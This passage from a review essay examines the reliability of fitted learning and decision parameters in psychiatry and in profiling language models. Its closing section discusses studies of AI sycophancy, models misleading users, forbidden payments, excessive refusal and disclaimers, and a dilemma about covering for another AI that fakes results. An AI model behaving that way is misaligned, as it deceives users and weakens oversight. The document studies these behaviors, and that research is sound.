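The condition about unrelated errors matters for language models. Suppose a model favors whichever option comes first, and the game and the safety test list the options in the same order. The two scores then share an error, and the correlation between them can be too high.

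### Why studies disagree about reliability

Pike and colleagues call their reliability good to excellent. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* (Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues, 2023) concluded that the usual games and models are too unreliable to describe individuals. The researchers retested people after five weeks, 69 on a two-armed bandit and 47 on a reversal game, in which the better option changes. Learning rates on the bandit had a correlation of 0.02 to 0.27 between the two sessions, depending on the equation and the fitting method. Personality questionnaires given at the same sessions had a correlation of 0.68 or higher.

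Part of the disagreement is about labels. Pike and colleagues count 0.60 as good and 0.75 as excellent, while Schaaf and colleagues reserve "good" for 0.75 and above and call anything below 0.50 poor. An average of 0.43 is therefore "fair" on the first scale and "poor" on the second.

Reliability also depends heavily on the fitting method. On Schaaf and colleagues' bandit, the reliability of the inverse temperature rose from 0.07 to 0.41 when they replaced separate fits with a hierarchical one, using the same choices. They cite an earlier study in which the reliability of learning rates ranged from −0.20 to 0.95 depending on how the researchers cleaned and fitted the data. Joint fitting raised average reliability for Pike and colleagues but did not improve it for learning rates on the bandit.

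Some of the spread must be sampling error. With 69 people, an observed correlation of 0.24 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.45.

But the players themselves may also have changed over the five weeks. Schaaf and colleagues simulated players whose parameters never changed, with the same number of trials as the real ones. In these simulations, the learning rate for losses correlated at about 0.85 between sessions under the better methods of fitting, so the procedure could have detected stable learners. Mood explained a little of the change. On the bandit, people under stress reacted more to losses, and happier people reacted less. Some players may also have switched strategy, for instance by learning for a while and then sticking with one option, which a single learning rate describes badly.

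The last source of disagreement is which parameter a study reports. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026) asked 163 healthy volunteers to rate their mood after every outcome in a lottery, a quiz or a puzzle game, and to do so again in a second session two weeks later. Their model treats mood as a baseline plus a weighted sum of past outcomes, with a forgetting factor that sets how fast the influence of old outcomes fades. The weight on outcomes was fairly stable between sessions in all three games (0.49 to 0.62), as was the baseline in the quiz and the puzzles (0.59 and 0.46). The forgetting factor's stability was only about 0.2. Another parameter, for how much a good mood makes the next outcome seem better, showed no significant stability and was hard to recover even from simulated data.

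The forgetting factor works much like a learning rate. So in both studies, the parameter that sets how fast old outcomes fade was among the least stable, while parameters that scale the overall response were more stable. This is a problem for behavioral phenotypes because the learning rate is the parameter researchers most like to interpret.

Carrillo and colleagues also checked whether stability depends on replaying the same game. In the puzzle task, half the volunteers got the same sequence of successes and failures both times and half got a new one. The correlation between the two sessions in the weight on outcomes was 0.77 for the same sequence and 0.59 for a new one. The difference was not statistically significant, and the team concludes that the sequence matters little, but a study of this size could easily miss a real effect. The sequence matters much more for a language model at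 temperature 0, because repeating the same payouts should produce nearly the same choices, so the retest mostly checks that the software still works.

None of these studies found fitted scores to be clearly more stable than simple counts. In Schaaf and colleagues' bandit task, how often players repeated a choice after winning correlated at 0.53 between sessions, well above the correlation for any learning rate. In Carrillo and colleagues' study, average mood was at least as stable as the fitted baseline. The case for fitting therefore depends on whether the parameters mean something beyond the game that produced them.

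### The same name in a different game

Pike and colleagues found little sign of that. The strongest correlation between inverse temperatures in two different games was 0.23, or 0.35 in a joint model. Grouping all the parameters by supposed mental process described the retest data no better than grouping them by game. Their test of learning rates was weak because only two of the winning models had any, and one of those models was for the unreliable dot game.

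Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) ran a better test in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*. They gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning games in a single session, so changes over weeks could not explain any differences.

| Game | Learning rate for wins (average) | Learning rate for losses (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Match butterflies to flowers; the pairs stay fixed but feedback is sometimes wrong | 0.22 | fixed at 0 in the best model |
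| Find the coin; the correct box keeps switching | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Learn the right button for up to five pictures; feedback is always right | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The same people looked like slow learners in one game and very fast learners in another. Learning rates varied more between games than between people playing the same game. Much of this makes sense, because fast updating helps when the correct box keeps moving. In the picture game, the best-fitting equation also had a separate working-memory component, which probably accounts for most of the fast learning and leaves little for the learning rate to explain.

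A parameter could still be useful if people ranked in the same order on it from game to game, but their order was only weakly consistent. A person's learning rate for wins in the butterfly game weakly predicted their rate in each of the other two games, but the rates in the coin and picture games did not predict each other. The learning rate for losses even changed with age in contradictory ways, rising into early adulthood in the picture game but dipping to a low in the early teens in the coin game.

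Eckstein and colleagues then worked out how much of this was noise. They simulated players who used identical parameters in all three games, refitted the parameters, and measured how well the fitted values carried over between games. For most parameters and most pairs of games, real people's values carried over less well than the simulated players' did. This check takes little effort and would work just as well for language models.

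High reliability also doesn't guarantee that a parameter is named correctly. Nassar and Gold (*A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, 2013) fitted common learning equations to simulated players and found that an incomplete equation can pass the standard tests of fit and still give biased parameters. This bias can repeat in every session. For example, if the equation leaves out a habit that then affects the fitted inverse temperature, the estimate can be very repeatable but wrongly labeled.

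### What counts as one individual

Reliability statistics compare individuals. In psychiatry these are people, but with language models an individual could be a single run, a model together with its prompt, a checkpoint (one saved set of weights), or a whole family of models from one developer.

Studies usually treat each run of a model as the equivalent of one person. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 language-model "agents" in two games about outguessing an opponent. The agents were all runs of four models. In rock-paper-scissors, each person faced three opponents but each run faced only one, so the researchers joined three separate runs to make one "participant". Joining runs was reasonable for their purpose, but it shows how little a run resembles a person.

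In their other game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The fitted equation has one parameter for how fast the player learns the employer's habits and another for how much the player considers what the employer expects. Among the 67 people, those who gave more weight to the employer's expectations switched more often and earned more. For the language models, Sohail and colleagues estimated that the parameters' variance between runs was close to zero in every group, and they conclude that the links between parameters and behavior can be interpreted only for humans.

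This is what one should expect. Weighing one person 200 times gives a very precise weight, and no information about whether heavier people have more heart attacks. If a fraction $\rho$ of the variance lies between models, then $m$ runs of each of $k$ models carry as much information about the average across models as

$$\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. Three models with 200 runs each, and $\rho = 0.9$, come to 3.3 cases.

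The choice of individuals can also raise or lower a reliability score even if the measurement stays the same. Reliability is the variance between individuals divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. If runs of one model hardly differ, the score is near zero however repeatable the values are, as happened with the inverse temperatures stuck at the cap in the March 2026 bandit study. Including very different models raises the score. Suppose a fitted parameter has an error standard deviation of 0.05. Across models from different developers, with a standard deviation of 0.20, its reliability is 0.94. Across ten fine-tuned versions of one model, with a standard deviation of 0.03, it is 0.26. A developer choosing a treatment for those ten versions needs the reliability across them, which a study of rival chatbots would overestimate.

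Some researchers make up for the shortage of models by adding a different character description, or persona, to each prompt. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) cites a 2023 study that built its sample this way and found a personality test reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. The 2025 paper instead treats each model as one individual, which seems right, because a sample of personas mostly measures how well models follow instructions to play a part. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in the models' descriptions of themselves, and the choice of model for 0.3%.

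When choosing interventions, the individual should be whatever receives the intervention. If the options are all ways of fine-tuning, the individual is a checkpoint. If they include new prompts, the individual is the complete configuration that users interact with, which includes the checkpoint, its standing instructions, its tools and its reasoning setting. Checkpoints from one family resemble each other, so twenty fine-tuned copies of a model count as fewer than twenty independent cases.

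### How far wording, persona and version move the scores

Nearly all the evidence here comes from questionnaires and multiple-choice tests, so it concerns behavioral fingerprints more than fitted parameters, but it is still worrying. The review *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg on moral dilemmas, in which relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences. The review also cites studies in which trivial formatting changes, such as extra spaces or a different order of examples, changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

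*Persona Non Grata* (2026) measured the same problem for models answering multiple-choice questions in character. Results depended more on prompt format than on sampling temperature, and they were least stable on mathematics questions. Some changes were large enough to reverse the conclusions of a study about personas.

A prompt can change which equation best fits a model's choices, as well as the parameter values. Sohail and colleagues found this when they asked some models to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own. With the plain prompt, simple reward learning best described both DeepSeek and GPT-4.1. With the prediction step, DeepSeek's choices were best fitted by an equation in which the player tracks the opponent, and GPT-4.1's by one in which the player also tracks what the opponent expects. A developer comparing "the learning rate" before and after such a prompt would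 be comparing parameters from different equations. Even the best equation for DeepSeek under the plain prompt fitted poorly. DeepSeek chose to work on 1.4% of trials, while simulations from that equation did so on 66%.

Personas can stay stable across conversations and still drift within one. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had five models play patients and fill in an eating-disorder questionnaire. Scores barely changed between separate conversations, but they rose for four of the five models over nine exchanges of neutral talk. A retest that always starts a new conversation would miss this drift, which matters because long conversations are common in actual use.

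The largest recent measurement, reported in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. The researchers gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. Each model's answers agreed closely across repeats. A classifier identified the model from its answers in a held-out run about 84% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. When the classifier was trained on one language and tested on the other, its accuracy was still 73% to 78% at best. So there are stable differences between models that survive translation, although the language also shifted the scores, by amounts and in directions that varied by model.

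The models also left many items unanswered, and how many depended on the language. Kimi-K2 gave no valid answer to 34% of items in English and 6% in Chinese. These figures understate how often models failed to answer when asked, because the program asked up to five times and kept the first valid reply, even after four refusals.

Version updates are the least studied source of change. Shao and colleagues tested a second wording of their instructions and found that some models' scores moved noticeably, while those of GPT-5.4 moved little. But they ran the first wording in April 2026 and the second in late June, and providers may have changed the deployed systems in between. They acknowledge that the comparison mixes the effect of the wording with that of any updates. Repeating the April wording in June would have separated the two. Testing a sister model is not a safe substitute for a retest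 either. Gemini-2.5-Flash left 17% of items unanswered and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite left 2%, though the two Claude models in the study were nearly interchangeable.

### The checks to run, and when to stop

A developer who wants to use a fitted parameter should do the following before trying to forecast anything with it:

1. Simulate players across the whole range of values that the language models produce, with the planned number of trials, and confirm that refitting recovers them.
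2. Repeat the game on a fixed version of the system, on different days and with new payout sequences. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the need for this, because rounding differences in the hardware and unannounced updates can still change the output.
3. Repeat it with equivalent prompts. *CAPE* (2025) offers a ready list of things to vary: the instruction, the paraphrase of each item, the wording of the options, their order, and the temperature. The game should also run in the middle of a long conversation as well as at the start of one.
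4. Measure the same parameter in a second game, and compare the agreement with a simulated ceiling, as Eckstein and colleagues did.
5. Change the tendency on purpose, for example by instructing the system to switch after every loss, and see whether the right parameter moves.
6. Run the whole set again after every update.

The third check will probably be the hardest to pass, and ordinary retesting can hide the failure. In an invented example, systems' true learning rates have a standard deviation of 0.10, each new wording shifts each system's rate by a different amount, typically about 0.15, and repeated runs differ by 0.03. Retesting with the same wording gives a reliability of 0.97 because the wording shifts each system by the same amount both times, but retesting with a different wording gives only 0.30. Averaging over ten wordings raises the reliability to 0.81, which is good enough for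 many uses, but a deployed system runs on one particular prompt and may not behave like its average.

The developer should stop if the parameter varies about as much between equivalent wordings as it does between the candidate systems, even after averaging over as many wordings as the developer can practically test. Reliability is then about 0.5, and if a median split decides which intervention each system gets, a third of the systems would be assigned to the other intervention on the next measurement. The exact cutoff is a judgment call, and it should be stricter for an expensive or risky intervention. If only the fourth check fails, the developer can still use the score to describe behavior in that one game, though a simple statistic such as the rate of switching after a loss will often describe it as well as the fitted parameter does.

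## How well fitted parameters have predicted treatment outcomes in psychiatry

A reliable parameter can still be useless for forecasting. Any forecasting rule fits the patients it was built on somewhat better than it fits others, so researchers need to test it on patients whose data were not used to build it. Few psychiatric studies have run such a test on fitted learning or choice parameters. The ones described here all concern depression, and their results may not apply to addiction or psychosis, which involve different symptoms and perhaps different parameters.

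### Differences between patients and healthy people

Parameters that differ between patients and healthy people are the obvious ones to try as predictors, but researchers disagree about which ones differ. *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* (Pike and Robinson, 2022) pooled 27 articles covering 1,242 patients and 1,843 controls. No parameter appeared in all 27. In the 19 articles with an inverse temperature, patients' values were 0.22 standard deviations lower on average, so they chose a little less consistently. Learning rates did not differ significantly, whether the articles used a single rate or separate rates for rewards and punishments.

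Pike and Robinson then tried to make the articles' results comparable. They used each article's fitted model to simulate the choices its participants would have made in five standard games, then fitted one set of equations to all the simulated choices. This reversed the result, as inverse temperature now barely differed (0.003 standard deviations) and patients had higher learning rates for punishments (0.107). Pike and Robinson give the simulation more weight because it uses every article. They suggest that therapists could teach patients to pause before changing their behavior after a bad outcome.

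There are two reasons for caution about the simulated result. The 95% interval around 0.107 is narrow (0.107 to 0.108) mostly because the team simulated so many choices, which gave the analysis about 15 million degrees of freedom from 3,085 people. The method also assumes that parameters fitted in one game carry over to another, but Eckstein and colleagues found that they often do not.

Both differences are too small to classify individuals reliably. If the parameter is normally distributed in both groups, the best cutoff would put 52% of people in the right group for a gap of 0.107 standard deviations, and 54% for a gap of 0.22. The group comparisons therefore do little to help researchers choose which parameter to try for a forecast.

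### Learning that changes as symptoms improve

*Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change* (Brown, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) studied 69 adults with depression and 32 without. Participants repeatedly chose between two abstract pictures, one of which gave the better outcome 75% of the time. Some blocks of trials offered large or small wins, and others large or small losses. The fitted equation had three parameters for each kind of block: a learning rate, a sensitivity that scales the difference between large and small outcomes, and a shift that makes every outcome seem better or worse than it is.

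Before treatment, the depressed participants who got less pleasure from life learned more slowly from wins. Across the whole sample, people with more distress valued losses more negatively. Twenty-eight of the patients then took a 12-week course of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to check their negative beliefs against evidence. They played the game again about 16 weeks after the first session. Patients whose symptoms improved more had a larger increase in their learning rate for wins and came to value losses less negatively. Changes in the other four parameters were not clearly linked to symptoms.

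The learning-rate result is fragile. Brown and colleagues used 90% intervals because they had predicted the direction of the changes, and the learning-rate interval runs from 0.001 to 0.41. A 95% interval would almost certainly include zero. The result for losses is firmer, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.77. The size of the learning-rate effects is also hard to judge, because two of the averages reported for them fall outside their own intervals. For example, the link between low pleasure and learning from wins appears as −0.14, with an interval of −0.12 to −0.03. The paper either mixes two scales or contains a misprint.

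Even a much stronger correlation between change in learning rate and recovery would not let a clinician predict who will recover. Suppose two patients both start with a learning rate of 0.2. During treatment, one patient's rate rises to 0.4 and their depression lifts, while the other's stays at 0.2 and they remain depressed. The change tracks recovery perfectly, but both patients had the same learning rate at the first appointment. The clinician can calculate the change only after treatment, when they can ask the patients how they feel.

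The design also does not show whether therapy improved learning, which then relieved the symptoms, or whether people who felt better for any reason played with more attention. Practice is an unlikely explanation, because parameters were stable in the 20 people without depression who repeated the game. Separating the effect of therapy from natural recovery would require a comparison with depressed patients who did not have CBT, which Brown and colleagues recommend for future work.

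They also suggest tailoring therapy to the profile, for instance by working on reward expectations with patients who get little pleasure and on the meaning of bad outcomes with patients who are mostly distressed. This assumes that the profile moderates the effect of therapy, which their study did not test.

### One group of therapy patients, analyzed twice

*Neural correlates of weighted reward prediction error during reinforcement learning* (Queirazza, Fouragnan and colleagues, 2019) tested 37 unmedicated people with depression before treatment. Each played 180 trials of a reversal game in a brain scanner, then started an online CBT course of six modules with weekly telephone support. Patients counted as responders if, two months after the course, their symptoms had fallen by at least half. There were 19 responders and 18 nonresponders.

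Eleven of the 18 nonresponders had dropped out. Six of them got worse and needed medication, and the other five stopped because the course was not helping. Counting them as failures is reasonable, but it means that nobody measured the later symptoms of most "nonresponders". The dropouts were also the most depressed at the start.

How well people played did not predict who would respond to treatment. In the best-fitting model, the learning rate rose and fell with recent surprises, and two of the four parameters differed between responders and nonresponders. One sets how much of the past the player uses to judge recent surprise, and responders used more. The other measures the tendency to repeat the last choice. The P values changed considerably when the team repeated the comparison with different definitions of a nonresponder.

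| Parameter | All 18 nonresponders | Without the dropouts | Dropouts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on recent surprises | 0.035 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Tendency to repeat | 0.045 | 0.90 | below 0.001 |

The difference in the first row could be real but modest, and so harder to detect with fewer patients. The difference in the second row cannot be a general one between people who benefit and people who don't, because it was absent in the nonresponders who finished the course. Neither result would have stayed significant after correcting for the four parameters tested. Adding all four parameters to a model based on starting symptoms improved its fit (P = 0.026), but Queirazza and colleagues checked the improvement only on the patients they had used to fit the model.

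Their main forecast used brain scans. For each patient, they mapped where brain activity tracked the fitted model's prediction errors, weighted by the changing learning rate. They then trained a classifier on 36 of these maps to predict the remaining patient's response, and repeated this for all 37 patients. The classifier correctly identified 12 of the 19 responders and 15 of the 18 nonresponders. This was a mild held-out test because every patient came from the same study and was scanned on the same scanner.

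The researchers got this result by using the fitted equation to decide what to look for in the scans. But a clinic would need the scanner as well as the game, and a symptom questionnaire predicted response nearly as well. Starting symptoms alone gave an area under the curve of 0.75, meaning that a randomly chosen responder had a 75% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen nonresponder. Adding the signal from the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, raised this to 0.83, not a significant gain. The team had also located that signal in the same patients, which probably made it look more predictive than it would be in new ones.

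Six years later, two of the researchers reanalyzed data from the same patients in *Prefrontal and parieto-occipital neural signatures of evidence accumulation* (Queirazza and Philiastides, 2025). They combined the basic learning rule with a drift-diffusion model, which uses response times as well as choices. The drift-diffusion model treats a decision as a noisy build-up of evidence that ends when the total reaches one of two boundaries. The drift rate is the speed of the build-up, the distance between the boundaries reflects how cautious the player is, and the starting point can favor one answer.

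None of the four fitted parameters differed significantly between responders and nonresponders before therapy, and none changed differently in the two groups. Parameter recovery was good, and simulations from the model reproduced the players' speed and accuracy, so poor model fit is unlikely to explain these results. A classifier using brain activity linked to the build-up of evidence did better than chance, with an area under the curve of 0.66.

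This null result is weak evidence that the groups don't differ. With 19 and 18 patients, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.95 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The difference in learning rate was about 0.6 standard deviations and close to significant (P = 0.07), so the study may have missed a useful difference. Queirazza and Philiastides acknowledge the low power. They also acknowledge that every patient had the same treatment, so their brain signal may mark people who would improve with any treatment.

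### Bupropion and placebo

*Using Drift Diffusion and RL Models to Disentangle Effects of Depression* (Dillon, Belleau and colleagues, 2024) used data from a drug trial. Seven of every eight patients started on a placebo and the rest on bupropion, an antidepressant that acts on dopamine and norepinephrine. After four weeks, most of the patients who had not improved on placebo switched to bupropion. Before treatment, the patients had played a game in which they had to say whether the mouth briefly shown on a cartoon face was short or slightly longer. Correct answers earned money three times as often for one length as for the other, so most players began to favor the answer that paid more often.

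Of the 26 patients who switched to bupropion and had usable data, 12 responded. Before treatment, the responders had shown a larger starting-point bias, meaning that their decisions began closer to the better-paid answer. Six of the 14 nonresponders had a lower bias than any responder. A clinic that withheld bupropion from patients below the lowest responder's bias would have spared those six an ineffective drug without denying it to anyone it helped. But that cutoff is based on these patients' outcomes, and nobody has tested it on new patients.

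Samples this small also exaggerate the effects that reach significance. With groups of 12 and 14 patients, a difference has to exceed about 0.8 standard deviations to reach the usual significance level. If the true difference were 0.3, every significant estimate in the right direction would be at least two and a half times too large. Dillon and colleagues also compared 11 measures for two outcomes (response to placebo and response to bupropion) in each of two sessions. Four of these 44 comparisons stood out, but about two would pass a 5% threshold by chance.

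The patients' second session, three weeks after the first and about a week before the switch to bupropion, provides a partial check. If the bias is a stable sign of who will respond, it should have appeared again. The difference was in the same direction but weaker, and a regression using the second session's data found nothing significant. Only 23 patients had usable data by then, so this is evidence against the finding but doesn't refute it. Dillon and colleagues cite an earlier study in support of the finding, in which people who responded to bupropion after another antidepressant had failed also showed a stronger bias beforehand. That study used a simple score calculated from right and wrong answers, so it didn't need a fitted model.

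Starting-point bias did not differ between placebo responders and non-responders. A moderator could produce this pattern, but the team did not test whether the two relationships differed, and with 11 placebo responders, such a test would have had little chance of detecting a difference.

In the same paper, a separate learning equation gave placebo responders a learning rate 1.8 standard deviations higher than that of nonresponders. Dillon and colleagues call the effect sizes from this equation implausibly large. The learning rate's reliability within the session was only 0.33 when they compared the first half of the trials with the second, and about zero when they compared odd and even trials. Noise shrinks differences between groups, so even with a reliability of 0.33, the true gap would have to be more than 3 standard deviations. The starting-point bias was much more consistent, with a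 reliability of 0.81 or above in that session.

### Relapse after stopping antidepressants

The best positive result concerns patients who had recovered on antidepressants. About one in three such patients relapse within six months of stopping the drugs, and doctors cannot reliably predict who will. The evidence is conflicting even for the number of previous episodes, a standard guide to risk.

For *Computational Mechanisms of Effort and Reward Decisions in Patients With Depression*, Berwian, Wenzel and colleagues (2020) recruited 123 patients in Switzerland and Germany who had recovered from depression, along with 66 healthy people. All the patients were on antidepressants and later stopped taking them. Participants played a game, described in the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Decision time predicts the risk of depression relapse*. They had five seconds to choose between tapping a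 key 20 times for one point and tapping it 100 times for three to seven points, and then had to do the tapping. Each person made 60 such choices.

In the main sample, 21 patients relapsed within six months and 39 did not. The patients who later relapsed had taken longer to make decisions, an average of 1.95 seconds compared with 1.67 for the others, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations. Decision time predicted relapse with an accuracy of 0.66. Berwian and colleagues applied the same prediction rule to a separate, smaller sample, where its accuracy was 0.71 (P = 0.03).

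The reported accuracy of 0.66 is barely better than predicting that every patient would stay well, which would have been right for 39 of the 60 (65%) but missed every relapse. The groups differed by 0.77 standard deviations, so a cutoff halfway between them would put about 65% of each group on the correct side. The reported accuracy is therefore what we would expect if the rule worked about equally well for both groups. On that assumption, a patient's estimated risk of relapse would rise from 35% to about 51% after a slow result and fall to about 22% after a fast one. Some patients would want to know that before deciding whether to stop.

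This study stands out for its check on a separate sample, but that sample had only 27 patients, so the measured accuracy of 0.71 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.86.

Decision time is measured directly, though, rather than estimated by fitting a model. Berwian and colleagues also fitted a drift-diffusion model and found that patients who relapsed needed more evidence before choosing the low-effort option (a gap of 0.65 standard deviations, P = 0.02), which may help explain why they were slow. But the forecast that also worked in the second sample used the raw times, and differences between groups in that sample were generally not significant. Decision time also has no obvious counterpart in a language model, whose response time depends mostly on the hardware and on how much text it writes.

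Every patient in the study stopped medication, some sooner than others. Decision time is therefore a prognostic measure for people who stop. Without a comparison group that stayed on the drug, the study does not show who should stay on it.

Later work on effort supports the general picture but doesn't test the forecast. *A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression* found that unmedicated people, both currently depressed and recovered, were less willing to exert effort for rewards. Kuhn, Cooper and colleagues also compared 40 recovered adults with 68 healthy ones.

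### A reliable parameter that did not forecast

In January 2026, members of the same research program reported a clear negative result from the same group of patients. Elad, Story and colleagues (2026), in *Delay discounting correlates with depression but does not predict relapse*, tested how strongly people prefer money now to more money later. In their equation, a reward $R$ that arrives after $d$ days has the present value

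$$V = \frac{R}{1 + Kd}$$

where $K$ is the discount rate, and a higher $K$ means more impatience. The recovered patients had an average $K$ of 0.0065, so €75 in 20 days was worth about €66 to them today. Healthy people had an average of 0.0037, which makes the same offer worth about €70.

The discount rate was a promising measure. Earlier studies had linked it to depression and to serotonin, which most antidepressants affect. The model fit well, predicting 85% of choices. Patients' discount rates in two sessions correlated at 0.72, a higher correlation than for most of the learning rates that psychologists have retested. Patients had higher discount rates than healthy people, and rates were higher in people with more symptoms. Elad and colleagues also registered their analysis plan in advance.

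The discount rate did not predict relapse. Of the 80 patients who could be followed, 28 relapsed and 52 stayed well, and the two groups had nearly the same discount rates at the start. The regression, which drops unhelpful predictors, dropped the discount rate. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy for relapsers and for the others) was 0.5, the same as guessing. The plan was to build a prediction rule on the Zurich patients and test it on the Berlin patients, but the Zurich data produced no rule to test.

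In Elad and colleagues' sample, relapsers were slightly more patient than non-relapsers, a difference of 0.10 standard deviations in the opposite direction to the prediction. The 95% interval extends only to about 0.36 in the predicted direction, so a gap as large as the one for decision time is very unlikely. Elad and colleagues warn that they could have missed a modest effect, since their sample had only a 55% chance of detecting a gap of 0.5 standard deviations, but the interval is more decisive than that figure suggests.

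They also tested a more promising version of the idea behind the CBT study, that a shift in a parameter soon after patients stopped their medication would give early warning of relapse. Symptoms rose slightly after patients stopped, but discount rates did not, and changes in the discount rate did not distinguish those who later relapsed.

This result also affects how much to trust the decision-time result. Elad and colleagues cite three earlier analyses of the same cohort, and the more measures researchers test on one set of patients, the more likely one will seem to predict relapse by chance. The check on a second sample reduces that risk somewhat, but a new cohort would reduce it much more. If a third of patients relapse, a study needs about 140 patients with known outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.5 standard deviations between those who relapse and those who don't, or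 about 215 for a gap of 0.4. The researchers should set the cutoff beforehand and compare the forecast with one based on symptoms and medical history.

The table lists the outcome studies, with gaps in standard deviations (SD).

| Study | Patients and treatment | Measure | Result | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 28, CBT | Changes in learning from wins and in the valuation of losses | Both tracked symptom change | None; not a forecast |
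| Queirazza and colleagues | 37, online CBT | Weight on recent surprises; tendency to repeat | P = 0.035 and 0.045 for response, but dependent on dropouts | Brain signal only: 27 of 37 correct |
| Queirazza and Philiastides | The same 37 | Four learning and drift-diffusion parameters | No significant difference by response | Brain signal only: area under the curve 0.66 |
| Dillon and colleagues | 26, bupropion after placebo | Starting-point bias | Larger in the 12 responders | None |
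| Berwian and colleagues | 60 in the main sample, stopping antidepressants | Raw decision time | Relapsers slower by 0.77 SD | Accuracy 0.71 in a second sample |
| Elad and colleagues | 80, stopping antidepressants | Discount rate | No difference by relapse (0.10 SD in the wrong direction) | No usable rule to test |

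## Whether a language model's profile predicts its behavior outside the test

A language model's score on a game or questionnaire has to predict harmful or unwanted behavior in realistic work, such as misleading a user about what a search found or making a payment that the rules forbid. It has to do so for tasks or models that were not used to build the forecast. The forecast should also be more accurate than a simple guess, for instance that a new model will misbehave about as often as the one it replaces.

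Many profiling studies don't test whether a profile predicts behavior outside the test. For example, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, gave 18 models 21 prompts. Some tested reasoning, such as how objects would fall in a world with stronger gravity. Others tested whether a model went along with a false premise (one asked for help planning a drone flight across a flat Earth) or answered consistently when the wording changed. Claude Opus 4.1 scored the answers against written rubrics. The largest models scored about the same on reasoning, but their scores for resisting false premises ranged from 0.25 for Grok-4 to a perfect 1.00 for two models, including Claude Opus 4.1, which had graded its own answers.

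Pei and colleagues write that knowing a model's default style is crucial for predicting what it will do in new situations, but they report no such prediction. Their fingerprints describe how 18 models answered 21 prompts. With so few prompts, one unusual answer can noticeably change a model's score.

### Self-reports and behavior

The easiest way to profile a model is to ask it about itself. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models standard questionnaires on personality and self-control, then tested them on tasks adapted from psychology. The tasks measured risk-taking in a card game, social bias, how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy, and whether they changed their answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the same direction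 as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Only one model, the largest Qwen, did clearly better than chance.

The questionnaire may have been part of the problem, because broad personality traits predict specific behaviors weakly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. For *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), most of the same team therefore asked about the exact behavior, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. They tested 11 models, sometimes with the questionnaire and the task in one conversation and sometimes in separate ones. The table shows the average correlation between answers and behavior.

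| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty (confidence that matches accuracy) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy (giving in to the user's opinion) | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The right-hand column is the relevant one for deployment, since users will not start their conversations with a questionnaire. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation there. The correlation for Qwen 235B, which had looked promising in both studies, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

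The questionnaire acted as a prompt, which explains the sycophancy result. When it was still in the conversation, the models tended to follow the policy it described, and without it they did something else. Their answers were fairly consistent between the two setups (a correlation of 0.59), but their behavior was not (−0.02). For implicit bias, by contrast, behavior hardly changed between setups. Stronger stated intentions to avoid stereotypes went with more stereotyped responses, so a forecaster would have to reverse the sign of the prediction.

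Both studies looked for correlations within each model as the researchers varied the temperature, the random seed and the standing instructions. A developer comparing several models needs to know whether the models that report more caution also behave more cautiously. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using questions written for language models about habits such as refusing too readily and adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered the 300 questions 30 times. Contreras also collected 2,500 answers to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them.

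The questionnaire easily passed the usual reliability checks, but the average correlation between a model's self-report and the human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. For guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably, it was −0.14. Noise in the ratings can't explain that, because they were reliable enough to allow a correlation of up to 0.78. The correlation for verbosity was higher, at 0.40, but its interval also included zero. With 25 models, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.53 or larger, so Contreras could have missed a moderate link for any single trait, but the average across traits is much stronger evidence.

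Contreras also found a problem with using a language model as the judge, as Pei and colleagues did. On responsiveness (how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request), self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings from other language models and at 0.18 with ratings from people. The difference was only just significant (P = 0.04). If the difference holds up, a researcher who checked a questionnaire against an AI judge would conclude that it worked, even though human ratings of the same answers would give little support for that conclusion.

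### Choices as predictors

Choices should be better evidence than self-descriptions, and there is some support for this. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions each. In one, the model has found that another AI is faking its results, but exposing it would halt medical trials that are helping dying patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled the values behind each action, and the researchers ranked 16 values for each model by how often it chose the actions each value supported. When they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which values mattered more, the resulting rankings had slightly negative correlations with the rankings from choices.

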